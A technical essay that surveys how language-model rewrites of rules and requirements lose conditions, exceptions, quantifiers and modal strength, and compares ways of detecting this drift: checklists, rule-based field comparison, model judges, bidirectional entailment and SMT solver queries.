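The high scores for exceptions probably don't mean that the models handled exceptions well. If nine in ten rules had no exception, and two empty fields counted as a match, a system that always left the field blank would score 0.9. Datla and colleagues don't report how many rules had an exception. The low scores for conditions are also hard to interpret, because a model can word a condition differently from a person, or divide a passage into different rules, without changing what the policy requires.

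Their list of recurring failures is more informative, although it gives no counts. The models softened or dropped qualifiers. They assigned rules the wrong scope when the important words were in another part of the document, and they had trouble with nested exceptions and negations. They also blurred the differences between "may", "should" and "shall". The form may have contributed to that last failure, because it has a field for severity but none for modal strength, so "should" survives only if the model copies it into the text of the requirement.

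Nested exceptions are difficult partly because each layer reverses the effect of the one before it. Suppose R1 ended with "unless the user has opted out, except when the dose exceeds the recommended maximum". Dropping the whole "unless" clause would strengthen the rule, but dropping only the inner exception would weaken it, because the assistant could then give a user who has opted out a dangerously high dose without a warning.

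Merging near-duplicate rules can also lose a duty. Datla and colleagues give an example from the AI Act, which restricts the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias. One extracted rule requires providers to verify and document that other data would not be enough. Another requires them to record why the sensitive data were necessary and why alternatives would not work. The system merged the two into a single obligation. A merged rule that mentions only the records would be weaker, because a provider could record a reason without ever having tried an alternative.

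A drifted rule can still appear to work. Datla and colleagues gave an AI assistant safeguards based on three of the HIPAA rules, and its violation rate on 60 prompts fell from 34% to 5%. The judge model compared the answers with the extracted rules, so this result doesn't show whether those rules matched HIPAA.

### Constraints that checklists leave out or add

Some evaluators turn an instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions and pass an output only if every answer is yes. Leaving out a necessary question makes the checklist looser than the instruction, and adding an unnecessary one makes it stricter.

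Model-written checklists often omit items that experts include and add items that experts don't. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) compared checklists generated by five methods with checklists that experts had written from the same instructions. The methods recovered 26.3% to 53.8% of the experts' items, and 54.1% to 76.2% of the items they generated matched none of the experts'. Longer checklists were not reliably better. One method averaged more than 13 items per instruction but still missed about 60% of the experts' items.

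Models made better decisions with the experts' checklists than with their own, although an item that the experts didn't write isn't necessarily wrong. Seven models picked the better of two responses, from pairs chosen because they were hard to judge. The models agreed with the human preference 46.7% to 60.4% of the time with their own checklists, and 73.4% to 85.3% of the time with the experts' checklists.

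In one example, a user asks for code that converts every possible SQL database query to another format. The experts' checklist required the response to acknowledge that this is unrealistic and to define which queries it supports. The model's checklist omitted this requirement, treated "all cases" as mandatory, and required software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned. Under the model's checklist, a solution that was honest about its limits failed, while one that falsely claimed to handle everything passed.

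Many of the missing items were implicit in the instruction, as in this example. R1 states its condition and exception explicitly, so a model would probably omit them less often. But it may be just as likely to add items. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that models often produce criteria that appear in no human-written checklist. Showing models checklists for similar queries reduced these extra criteria but led to redundant items.

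More recent models can still add requirements that make a checklist fail most correct reports. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote checklists for grading security reports. The researchers knew which reports were correct because they had planted the security problems. Their own six-item checklists passed 95.8% of the correct reports, while the model's twelve-item checklists passed 4.2%. Both sets failed every flawed report. Almost all the items that wrongly failed a report required content outside the task, such as advice on how to fix a problem.

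Small mistakes add up when an output has to pass every item. If each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of correct outputs, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct outputs pass, even though each item would look reasonable on its own.

The study by Asgari and colleagues also contains an example of a narrowed quantifier. One checklist item asked whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the checklists, it replaced this open-ended item with a list of the weaknesses it expected. Among reports that omitted a weakness nobody had anticipated, the proportion caught fell from 100% to 25%.

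Checklist errors also matter when developers use checklists to train models. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to follow instructions such as length limits, using another model, GPT-OSS-20B, to judge each checklist item. The trained model scored 75.1% on an instruction-following test when it had written the checklists itself before training, 82.4% when the stronger model DeepSeek R1 had written them, and 85.9% with the true constraints. One of their examples of a poor item also shows how quantifiers get lost. For the instruction "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris", the item requires the response to mention Paris and use three bullet points, so a response with one point about Paris and two about Rome would pass.

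### Code that ran and obliged the wrong people

Dropped conditions can be hard to notice even when the rewrite is a runnable program. Wiles asked GPT-4 to translate four English rules into code that works out who has which obligation. Three of the translations ran and looked plausible but encoded the wrong rule, which Wiles discovered only when preparing the paper. The test used only the January 11, 2024 version of the model, in a single session, so it illustrates a kind of error but can't indicate how often today's models make it.

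Under one rule, people who are not wearing a tie or are blond ought to leave the room. The code's output was that everybody ought to leave. This was correct for three of the four people in GPT-4's tests, so only the result for Alice, who wore a tie and wasn't blond, revealed the mistake.

Another rule obliges a manager's secretary to note down any action the manager is obliged to perform. GPT-4's code never checked whether the person was a manager. In a comment on one test, GPT-4 had written that there should be no obligation because "Dave is not a manager", but the code produced one anyway. Both programs left out a triggering condition, which made the rules stricter.

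The third error was in the check for a rule that satellites must stay more than 200 kilometers from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it counted a satellite 400 kilometers directly above the station as zero kilometers away. Any satellite more than 200 kilometers away along the surface is also more than 200 kilometers away in space, so this check was too strict as well.

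Testing the rewrite of R1 only on answers that need a warning would miss the same kind of mistake. The tests also need answers that comply with R1 without a warning, such as one about train times and another that gives a dose to a user who has opted out. If the hypothesis is false for either answer, the rewrite has lost the condition or the exception.

### Overgeneralization in summaries

The largest body of evidence on lost quantifiers comes from research summaries. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. Coders looked for conclusions that were generic ("parental warmth is protective"), in the present tense, or worded as recommendations. They counted an overgeneralization when a summary had such a conclusion and the original had none.

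The researchers used three prompts: a plain request for a summary, one that told the model to work step by step, and one that told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. For four of the models, these are the rates of overgeneralization on 100 medical abstracts with the plain request and with the accuracy prompt:

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
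| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

The reverse error, a summary narrower than the original, occurred in at most 4% of these cases. Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model in the table except Claude. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason to test whether an instruction such as "preserve the exact meaning" helps before relying on it.

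Across the models whose errors Peters and Chin-Yee broke down by type, the most common change was from a quantified statement to a generic one. One summary called a diabetes drug "an effective and safe treatment option", where the original result was that two specific doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may use generics so often because they overestimate how credible generics are.

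Rewriting "60% of patients improved" as "patients improve" broadens a finding, but the same change would often weaken a requirement, as it did in the loose description of R1. Dropping a qualifier can also weaken a requirement. A rule that requires "a warning about the maximum dose" becomes easier to satisfy if it is shortened to require only "a warning".

The effect of temperature also needs testing before anyone relies on it. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature zero than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature zero, led to more changes in certainty. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results may be right. A low temperature might preserve "every" in a requirement and still change "may be" to "is".

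## Checking a rewrite part by part and with a model as judge

Many of the changes described so far affect only one or two words, so general similarity measures are poor at finding them. *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to rewrite software requirements and reports two similarity scores for each rewrite. The first is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The second compares numerical representations of the sentences' meaning. Inthongsuk and colleagues caution that a high score can't rule out an added "not" or a changed number, and they leave the decision to the user.

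For R1, the rule on safety warnings, the Jaccard index ranks the rewrites in the wrong order. Changing "must" to "should" turns R1 into a recommendation, but the two versions share 18 of their 20 distinct words, a score of 0.90. The faithful hypothesis scores 0.63 because it drops the modal and rearranges the sentence. Any threshold low enough to accept the faithful hypothesis would also accept the recommendation.

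Looking for particular changes works better. A program can compare the requirement and the hypothesis field by field, or a language model can read both and judge whether they mean the same thing.

### Comparing two records by rule

A rewrite of R1 might read, "Every answer in the transcript that gives a medication dose includes a safety warning or a link to one." It has drifted in two places, because it drops the exception for users who have opted out and accepts a link in place of a warning.

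To check it by rule, a program first extracts a record from the rewrite, using the same fields as the requirement record. It then compares the two records and reports every field that differs. If it compares the entries as they stand, the result is:

| Field | R1 | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The assistant | None stated | Different |
| Action | Include a safety warning in the answer | Include a safety warning or a link to one | Different |
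| Modal strength | Mandatory | None stated | Different |
| Polarity | Positive | Positive | Same |
| Quantifier | Every answer | Every answer | Same |
| Condition | The answer gives a medication dose | The answer gives a medication dose | Same |
| Exception | The user has opted out | None stated | Different |
| Threshold | None stated | None stated | Same |

Only two of the four differences are drift. The actor is missing because every answer in the transcript comes from the assistant. The modal is missing by design, so the program should compare R1's strength with the separate tag instead.

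A program that fills the exception field by looking for words such as "unless" and "except" would flag the faithful hypothesis along with the drifted rewrite, because the faithful hypothesis expresses the exception as "to a user who has not opted out". Turning every exception into a negated condition before comparing fixes this. R1 then has two conditions, that the answer gives a dose and that the user has not opted out. The faithful hypothesis has both, and the drifted rewrite has only the first.

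A rule-based comparison gives the same result every time and identifies the field that changed. But it can't tell a harmless difference in wording from a real one unless somebody has anticipated it. Changing "contains a safety warning" to "includes a safety warning" preserves the meaning, while changing "a safety warning" to "a link to a safety warning" alters it, but a comparison of strings only shows that both pairs differ.

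### Giving both texts to a model

The other detector is a model prompted with R1 and the rewrite and asked to decide whether the rewrite preserves R1's meaning. The prompt can also include a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). The model returns a verdict and a reason.

A correct reply would reject the drifted rewrite of R1 and explain that it now requires a warning for users who have opted out and counts a link as a warning. The model needs no list of synonyms and can usually infer an unstated actor from context. However, the prompt has to specify which changes are intentional. If it doesn't mention the separate tag, the model could reasonably flag the missing "must" in the hypothesis as an error.

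The main risk is a false approval, where the checker accepts a rewrite that changed the meaning. A field comparison covers every field, whereas a model may return "same meaning" without checking the requirement's exception.

### IDRAAK's comparison of detectors

*IDRAAK* (Ahir, 2026) compares both approaches and several combinations of them. The system checks translations of technical requirements, where "shall respond within 50 milliseconds" might become "should respond within 50 microseconds". Its record has most of the fields used here, plus fields for timing and the order of events, but none for quantifiers. Its comparison program also accounts for units, so it treats 1 kB and 1,024 bytes as equal.

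The test data are synthetic. Ahir generated 300 requirements from templates, 30 in each of ten engineering fields, and used a program to produce 890 variants. Of these, 748 deliberately changed the meaning and 142 were paraphrases that kept it. The language model in all the experiments was GPT-4o-mini, which is now long out of date.

Ahir describes six workflows. The simplest extracts both records with fixed text patterns and compares them by rule. A hybrid also has the model extract records, but keeps the pattern-based entries for numbers, units, modality and polarity. The third gives both texts to the model in a single call with six examples: a sound paraphrase, a changed number, a reversed polarity, a swapped entity, a weakened modal and an omission. The fourth also gives the model the differences that the rules found. The fifth passes the texts through eight specialised steps, or "agents",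 including one that checks for possible false alarms. The last translates the candidate back into the source language and compares the result with the original.

| Workflow | F1 | MCC | Missed drift (of 748) | False alarms (of 142) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.898 | 0.474 | 100 | 47 |
| Rules and model extract the records | 0.918 | 0.501 | 65 | 57 |
| One model call with six examples | 0.983 | 0.888 | 1–7 | 19–25 |
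| Model call with the rules' findings | 0.926 | 0.411 | about 20 | about 97 |
| Eight agents, run by rules | 0.898 | 0.474 | 100 | 47 |
| Always answering "drift" | 0.913 | 0 | 0 | 142 |

Ahir reports the F1 and MCC scores of the five workflows. The error counts follow from those scores and the benchmark's size, since only these counts would produce both. The last row is a baseline added for comparison.

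The single call was clearly the best, and it took 17 minutes for the whole benchmark, compared with 181 for the hybrid version. Ahir concludes that adding steps and agents doesn't necessarily improve detection, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The eight agents ran without a language model, so they applied the same rules as the simplest workflow and got the same score. There are no results for the eight agents with GPT-4o-mini, or for back-translation. In the workflow that gave the model the rules' findings, about 200 verdicts came from the rules alone because of request limits.

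### Why F1 misleads here

Both scores depend on four counts. True positives (TP) are drifted variants the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are drifted variants it misses. False positives (FP) are sound paraphrases it flags, and true negatives (TN) are sound paraphrases it accepts.

- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the correct labels. It ranges from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right, and random guessing gives 0 on average. For the rule-based comparison, it is (648 × 95 − 47 × 100) / √(695 × 748 × 142 × 195), or 0.474.

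F1 doesn't include true negatives, so accepting a sound paraphrase doesn't directly raise a detector's score. A program that always answers "drift" has 748 true positives, 142 false positives and no false negatives. Its F1 is 1,496 / 1,638, or 0.913, which is higher than the rule-based comparison's 0.898. Its MCC is 0/0, and Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, show that 0 is the sensible value in such cases. They also give a medical example in which 91 of 100 people are sick. A classifier that labels 99 of the 100 as sick, including all nine healthy people, has an F1 of 0.95 and an MCC of −0.03.

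MCC has a limitation too, because it changes with the proportion of drifted rewrites even when the judge's error rates stay the same. In Ahir's benchmark, 84% of the variants had drifted. If only 50 of a practitioner's 1,000 rewrites had drifted, the single-call judge, with the same error rates, would catch nearly all 50 but would also flag about 15% of the 950 sound rewrites, or roughly 145. Three quarters of its flags would be false alarms, and its MCC would fall from 0.888 to about 0.46.

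In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend averaging two rates that don't depend on the mix of drifted and sound rewrites. Sensitivity is the share of drifted rewrites that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound rewrites that it accepts. Their average, called balanced accuracy, is 0.5 for a program that always answers "drift", 0.77 for Ahir's rules and about 0.92 for the single call.

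Collot and colleagues want a single number because two rates can leave it unclear which judge is better. For a safety rule such as R1, however, a missed drift may do far more harm than a false alarm, and an average that weights them equally does not reflect that difference. It is better to report both rates and use balanced accuracy only for a first ranking.

The two rates also show how far a judge's estimate of the share of drifted rewrites will be from the true share. Collot and colleagues give the formula y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x), where x is the true share, y is the measured share, TPR is the sensitivity and FPR is the false alarm rate, meaning the share of sound cases that the judge flags. If 5% of rewrites had drifted, a judge with a sensitivity of 99% and a false alarm rate of 15% would flag about 19% of all rewrites.

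### Results by type of change

Most changes in the benchmark are easy to describe in a rule. Polarity changes (189) and modality changes (179) make up almost half of the drifted variants, and another 193 variants change a number or unit. Only 24 change scope, and only 21 change a condition.

The rules detected 95% of polarity changes and 92% of modality changes, but only 65% of omissions, 60% of changed terms and 55% of swapped entities. This is to be expected, since text patterns can match "not" and "shall" but not every possible wrong noun. The single call detected more than 91% of every type, so it missed at most two of the 24 scope changes and at most one of the 21 condition changes.

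These results are encouraging for detecting changes in modal strength, but less so for detecting dropped exceptions like the one in the rewrite of R1. IDRAAK's comparison program has a category for exceptions, but the benchmark has no variants of that type. Some of the benchmark's 19 omissions may still have removed an exception. The artificial test data are also easier than real rewrites. A template produces clean sentences, and a program that alters one element leaves the rest in place, while a model rewriting a long requirement can change several things at once. Some of the drift types in the six examples also appear throughout the test. Ahir acknowledges that generating and evaluating synthetic data can be circular, and that the study has no human baseline, so it is unknown whether engineers would agree with the labels or do better than the model.

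Results on ordinary text were much worse. Ahir used 805 sentence pairs from PAWS-X, whose paired sentences share most of their words but may differ in meaning, for example by swapping who did what. The rules had an MCC of −0.098, since the sentences seldom contain the units and modals that the patterns match. The single call reached 0.451, and giving the model the rules' findings raised this only to 0.459, too small a gain to show that they help. The scores imply that the single call wrongly flagged about 184 of 319 true paraphrases, and users would soon stop trusting a judge that rejects more than half of them. Ahir's text gives 319 as the number of pairs that differ in meaning and 486 as the number of paraphrases, but the scores fit only if these are swapped.

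### What the calibration result measured

A detector's confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Ahir reduced the single call's calibration error from 0.452 to 0.013 with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into a probability of being right.

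This result comes from 700 pairs in XNLI, a multilingual collection of NLI examples, not from requirements. Ahir counted entailment as "no drift" and the other two labels as "drift". The model flagged almost all of the roughly 350 entailed pairs as drift, and Ahir counted these flags as errors. But most were probably correct answers to the question in the prompt. For example, "A man is playing a sport" follows from "A man is playing soccer", but a rewrite that replaced the soccer sentence with the sport sentence would lose information. Ahir recognises that entailment works in one direction and sameness of meaning in both, and calls the mapping imperfect.

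The low error after scaling is also weak evidence that the confidence scores are useful. The model was right 51% of the time on these labels, so giving every verdict a confidence of 51% would nearly eliminate the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but it would not help a reviewer decide which verdicts to check first. Anyone who wants to send uncertain cases to people needs to measure calibration on labelled rewrites of their own requirements.

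### The same edit in a reworded passage

In Ahir's benchmark, most of the text around a change stays the same. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether judges still catch a change when the surrounding text also changes. The test used 80 short passages, mostly explanations of factual topics, from a public collection of text written by language models. Each passage received one planted edit, a deliberate change of meaning. Forty edits changed a modal, 29 changed a frequency or quantifier, and 11 changed the precision of a figure, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent".

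Each edit appeared in two versions of its passage. In the first, everything else stayed as it was. In the second, Gemma 4 31B had reworded all the other sentences but copied the edited sentence word for word. Four models then judged whether each version preserved the meaning of the original. In a third condition, they judged the reworded version again with a short checklist in the prompt. These are their false approvals:

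| Judge | Edit alone | Edit in reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Kaliutau compared verdicts on the same passage, which removes differences in difficulty between passages. Rewording increased false approvals by 23 percentage points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 60 for DeepSeek. No judge approved an edit on its own but rejected it in the reworded passage.

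One edit changed "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" to "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the edit when the rest of the passage was unchanged. When the rest was reworded, it approved the edit and described it as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", so it had detected the change but treated it as minor. Qwen's explanations contained both the old and the new wording in 13 of its 27 false approvals, while Gemma's never did. This suggests that some judges fairly often detected a change and approved it anyway.

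With the checklist, judges had to check every factual statement, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim, as well as the difference between possibility and necessity. They also had to treat a rewrite as unacceptable if it added, dropped or changed a commitment, even if the gist was the same. False approvals in reworded passages fell by 24 points for GLM, 34 for Qwen, 55 for Gemma and 76 for DeepSeek. The checklist both lists what to look for and sets a stricter standard, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. DeepSeek's "minor" shift suggests that the standard matters a great deal.

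Of 960 planned verdicts, 36 were missing, and only three of the eight comparisons met all the criteria Kaliutau had set in advance for completeness and control items. All eight effects would keep their direction whatever the missing verdicts had been.

A more serious complication is that the reworded passages often contained other changes. A review of 24 of them found a possible further shift in 20. The approvals were still wrong, since the planted edit alone was reason enough to reject. But a judge using the checklist may have rejected some passages for a different change and missed the planted one.

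A single annotator chose the edits, and nobody checked whether other people would agree that all of them change the meaning. The audit also didn't include fully reworded passages that kept the meaning. The only acceptable items were originals with a heading added, so a judge that rejected every rewording would have had a perfect score. GLM accepted 74 of 78 of the acceptable items without the checklist and 69 of 77 with it, which may be a small sign that the checklist makes judges reject too much.

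### One sentence at a time, with named dimensions

GLM and Qwen approved only one of 152 edits between them when the rest of the passage was unchanged. This is a good reason to check each requirement in its own call, with only its hypothesis and any introductory line it depends on. But isolation can't remove all the distraction, because a hypothesis nearly always rewords the requirement's own sentence, while Kaliutau's edited sentences differed from the originals in only a word or phrase.

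The prompt should also name the dimensions to compare. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had three annotators compare rewritten safety policies with the originals on six dimensions: strength of obligation, scope, exceptions, who has the burden of proof, what happens by default, and how serious something must be to count as a violation. For requirements, the record's fields cover the first three. The burden of proof is worth adding where a rule depends on missing information, such as an unknown opt-out setting.

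The prompt can have the model list every difference, instead of giving only a verdict, and leave the decision to a program or a person. A program that rejects any unexplained change of quantifier would have caught DeepSeek's "often" and "always", because the model had already named them.

A reviewer can also prompt the judge for a counterexample. Kaliutau suggests testing fidelity by looking for a situation that the source allows and the rewrite rules out. For a requirement, the reverse is also worth looking for. An answer that gives a dose without a warning to a user who has opted out complies with R1 but makes the drifted rewrite false. An answer that gives a dose and only links to a warning, for a user who has not opted out, violates R1 but makes the rewrite true. A reviewer can check such examples much faster than an abstract explanation.

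### Planted edits and sound paraphrases

A practitioner can test a judge before relying on it by giving it rewrites whose correct verdicts are known. The test needs both planted edits that change the meaning and sound paraphrases, because a judge that always gives the same verdict could score perfectly on a test with only one of them.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, applied such a two-sided test to seven models that graded scientific claims against the evidence for them. Three people confirmed which edits made a claim go further than its evidence. At comparable settings, the models kept their verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They responded to 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers, 37.9% of removed conditions and 21.0% of removed hedges. Grading a claim against evidence is a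 different task from comparing a rewrite with its original, and probably a harder one, so these rates don't predict how many drifted hypotheses a judge would miss. They do show that a judge can keep its verdict through harmless edits and still miss edits that matter, and that its rate for one type of edit is a poor guide to its rate for another.

A test set for R1 could start with items like these:

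| Hypothesis for R1 | Type | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| If an answer in the transcript gives a medication dose and the user has not opted out, the answer includes a safety warning. | Sound paraphrase | Approve |
| No answer in the transcript gives a medication dose to a user who has not opted out without including a safety warning. | Sound paraphrase | Approve |
| Almost every answer in the transcript that gives a medication dose to a user who has not opted out includes a safety warning. | Quantifier weakened | Reject |
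| Every answer in the transcript that gives a medication dose to a user who has opted out includes a safety warning. | "Not" deleted | Reject |
| Every answer in the transcript that gives a medication dose includes a safety warning. | Exception dropped | Reject |
| The faithful hypothesis, with the tag "recommended" | Strength weakened | Reject |

Kaliutau's results suggest planting each edit twice, once in the faithful hypothesis and once in a paraphrase of it. For example, "almost" could also be planted in a paraphrase that then begins "In almost all cases, if an answer in the transcript gives a medication dose".

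Paraphrases that preserve meaning can be harder to produce than planted edits. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim. Annotators found that 67.4% of the first batch had changed the meaning. Three revisions of the prompt didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected outputs containing any of a fixed list of such phrases reduced the share to 10.9%.

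Weng and colleagues rewrote policies using changes that are easier to control, such as switching between active and passive, replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from", and moving the exceptions to the front. They then had models judge AI agents' behaviour under the original and rewritten policies. These equivalent versions changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the variation from rerunning the same prompt, and moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four main models. A rewrite checker might have the same weakness, so some of its test paraphrases should put the exception in an unusual place.

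Adding a second judge catches more drift but rejects more sound rewrites. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) used two models to check edits to product and restaurant reviews. On its own, gpt-oss-120b accepted 58% to 68% of edits that had made a product review's opinion clearly stronger or weaker, but only 12% to 14% of those that had reversed it. Requiring the second model's approval as well cut acceptance of the changes in strength to at most 18%. But on restaurant reviews with human labels, requiring both approvals rejected half of the correct edits along with 84% of the failed ones. Some of those rejections were for awkward wording, which a hypothesis checker could ignore.

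Model judges are also inconsistent. When Klein resubmitted edits that both models had accepted, with the texts in a new order, both models accepted only 86% to 94% of them again, so it makes sense to run the test more than once and to swap the order of the two texts.

A few planted edits can't establish that a judge is reliable. If it catches all n edits of one type, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for that type is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Even if the judge had caught all 21 condition changes in Ahir's benchmark, the bound would be 13%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 edits of the same type with no misses.

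## Checking a rewrite by entailment and formal equivalence

Testing entailment in both directions, from requirement to hypothesis and from hypothesis to requirement, shows whether a rewrite has become looser or stricter, and so whether to expect false passes or false failures. A judge that only decides whether the two texts mean the same gives the same verdict for every kind of drift. A language model can test both entailments directly, or it can translate the texts into logic and leave the comparison to a program.

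### Testing both directions

If the requirement entails the hypothesis, then of the earlier sets, C (compliant outputs) lies inside T (outputs that make the hypothesis true). If the hypothesis entails the requirement, T lies inside C. Both entailments hold for a faithful hypothesis. Only the first holds for a weakened one, only the second holds for a strengthened one, and neither holds for an incomparable one.

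The table applies this to R1, the rule on safety warnings. The scores are invented examples of an NLI model's probability of entailment, with 0.7 as the cut-off.

| Hypothesis for R1 | R1 entails it | It entails R1 | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer gives a dose to a user who has not opted out without including a warning. | 0.95 | 0.93 | Faithful |
| Every answer that gives a prescription dose to a user who has not opted out includes a warning. | 0.92 | 0.15 | Weakened |
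| Every answer that gives a dose includes a warning. | 0.10 | 0.94 | Strengthened |
| Every answer that gives a dose includes a warning or a link to one. | 0.08 | 0.12 | Incomparable |

Asking a model only whether the meaning has changed can't replace asking the two questions. None of Ahir's drift detectors had an MCC above 0.101 on XNLI, where the correct label often depends on one-way entailment.

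### When the two texts differ in mood

This test doesn't work on R1 as it stands, because a duty and a description of behaviour don't entail each other. A strict NLI model would give even the faithful hypothesis low scores in both directions, like the incomparable hypothesis in the last row. A lenient model might accept both directions, but it would probably do the same if R1 had "should" instead of "must".

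The remedy is to compare the hypothesis with a description of what must be true for R1 to be satisfied: "For every answer in the transcript, either the answer gives no medication dose, or the user has opted out, or the answer includes a safety warning." The scores in the table assume this kind of comparison. A person or a template should build the description from the requirement record. If the model that wrote the hypothesis also writes the description, it can drop the exception from both, and the two will then pass the test as a match.

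Descriptions leave out modal strength, so the practitioner still has to compare the separate tag with the record. Alternatively, the practitioner can use normative wording in both texts, adding "The assistant is required to" to the hypothesis. The comparison then includes modal strength, but the model has to reason correctly about obligations and permissions.

### How well models draw these inferences

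Models are good at recognising paraphrased requirements. In *Natural Language Inference for Consistency Checking in Requirements Engineering*, Volkenandt and Rumpe (2026) had GPT-4o write paraphrases and contradictory versions of 2,497 real German requirements for vehicle components. From these they built 21,627 pairs, divided equally between entailment, contradiction and neutral. Both texts in each pair were requirements, so they did not differ in mood. GPT-4o classified 97.4% of the 20,000 test pairs correctly, and RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on general NLI data, classified 84.0% correctly. Pairs that had gone through three or more paraphrasing steps had error rates 39.5% to 75% higher, depending on the model.

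However, the dataset doesn't test one-way entailment. Its entailment pairs are paraphrases, which entail each other, so a model could score well without distinguishing the direction of entailment. One illustrative example treats what may be a weaker requirement as a contradiction. The original calls for a component designed for a minimum oil temperature of −35 °C, and the "contradictory" version changes this to −25 °C. A component that works at −35 °C would normally also work at −25 °C, so an engineer could reasonably conclude that the original entails the altered version.

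In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) did test single directions. They gave five models 640 problems in which the premise and hypothesis both state norms, and asked whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on five of the eleven patterns, first with instructions only and then with one solved example of each pattern in the prompt.

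| Inference | Example of a hypothesis | Expected answer | Instructions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must → may | "You can choose to take care of your health." | Follows | 56.7% | 81.7% |
| Not permitted → not required | "It is not the case that you must lie in court." | Follows | 100% | 100% |
| Not permitted → must not | "It is mandatory not to litter." | Follows | 71.7% | 90.0% |
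| May → must | "You are required to help others." | Does not follow | 100% | 100% |
| Must do A → must do A or B | "You must tell the truth or lie." | Does not follow | 40.0% | 100% |

The first two patterns are logically equivalent, because each is the contrapositive of the other, but GPT-4o accepted one far more often than the other. Ozeki and colleagues trace many of the errors to wording. GPT-4o took "can choose to" to mean the person has an option, which an obligation rules out. That seems a fair reading of the phrase, so some of these errors may reflect a flaw in the benchmark rather than in the model.

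In the two-way test, errors on "must → may" matter less than errors on "not permitted → must not". If a rewrite changes "is required to warn" to "is permitted to warn", a model can reject it just by recognising that the permission doesn't entail the duty, and GPT-4o was right about that pattern every time. If it also wrongly denied that the duty entails the permission, it would label the rewrite incomparable instead of weakened, but would still reject it. "Not permitted" and "must not" are equivalent, so a model that denies the inference between them rejects a faithful rewrite.

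The last pattern is Ross's paradox, and the benchmark follows the intuition that the inference is invalid. Comparing descriptions instead of requirements avoids the dispute, because an answer that includes a warning also includes a warning or a link.

Content also affected the results. With instructions only, GPT-4o was right 94.0% of the time when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72.3% when they didn't. An exception that lets an assistant leave out a safety warning might cause similar errors. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its overall accuracy only from 84.2% to 85.3%, while giving it examples raised it to 97.0%. Ozeki and colleagues caution that the models may have been copying surface patterns from the examples. Newer models probably do better, but the inference patterns in the study would make good test items for any model used in this way.

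### A solver's counterexample

Once both texts are formulas, a program called an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can do the inference instead of a language model. The solver looks for a situation that makes a formula true, and returns "sat" with an example if it finds one or "unsat" if it proves that none exists. To compare two formulas, a practitioner asks it for a situation in which they differ.

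This input compares R1 with the hypothesis that drops the exception, for a single answer:

```
(declare-const dose Bool)
(declare-const opted_out Bool)
(declare-const warning Bool)
(define-fun requirement () Bool
  (=> (and dose (not opted_out)) warning))
(define-fun hypothesis () Bool
  (=> dose warning))
(assert (not (= requirement hypothesis)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The result is "sat", with `dose` and `opted_out` true and `warning` false. This assignment describes an answer that gives a dose without a warning to a user who has opted out. The answer complies with R1 but makes the hypothesis false.

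Two narrower queries show the direction of the drift. If the solver searches for an answer that satisfies the requirement but not the hypothesis, it finds the same counterexample. If it searches for one that satisfies the hypothesis but not the requirement, it returns "unsat", because an answer that violates R1 must give a dose without a warning, and the hypothesis rules that out. Unlike an NLI score, these results prove that the rewrite strengthened the requirement.

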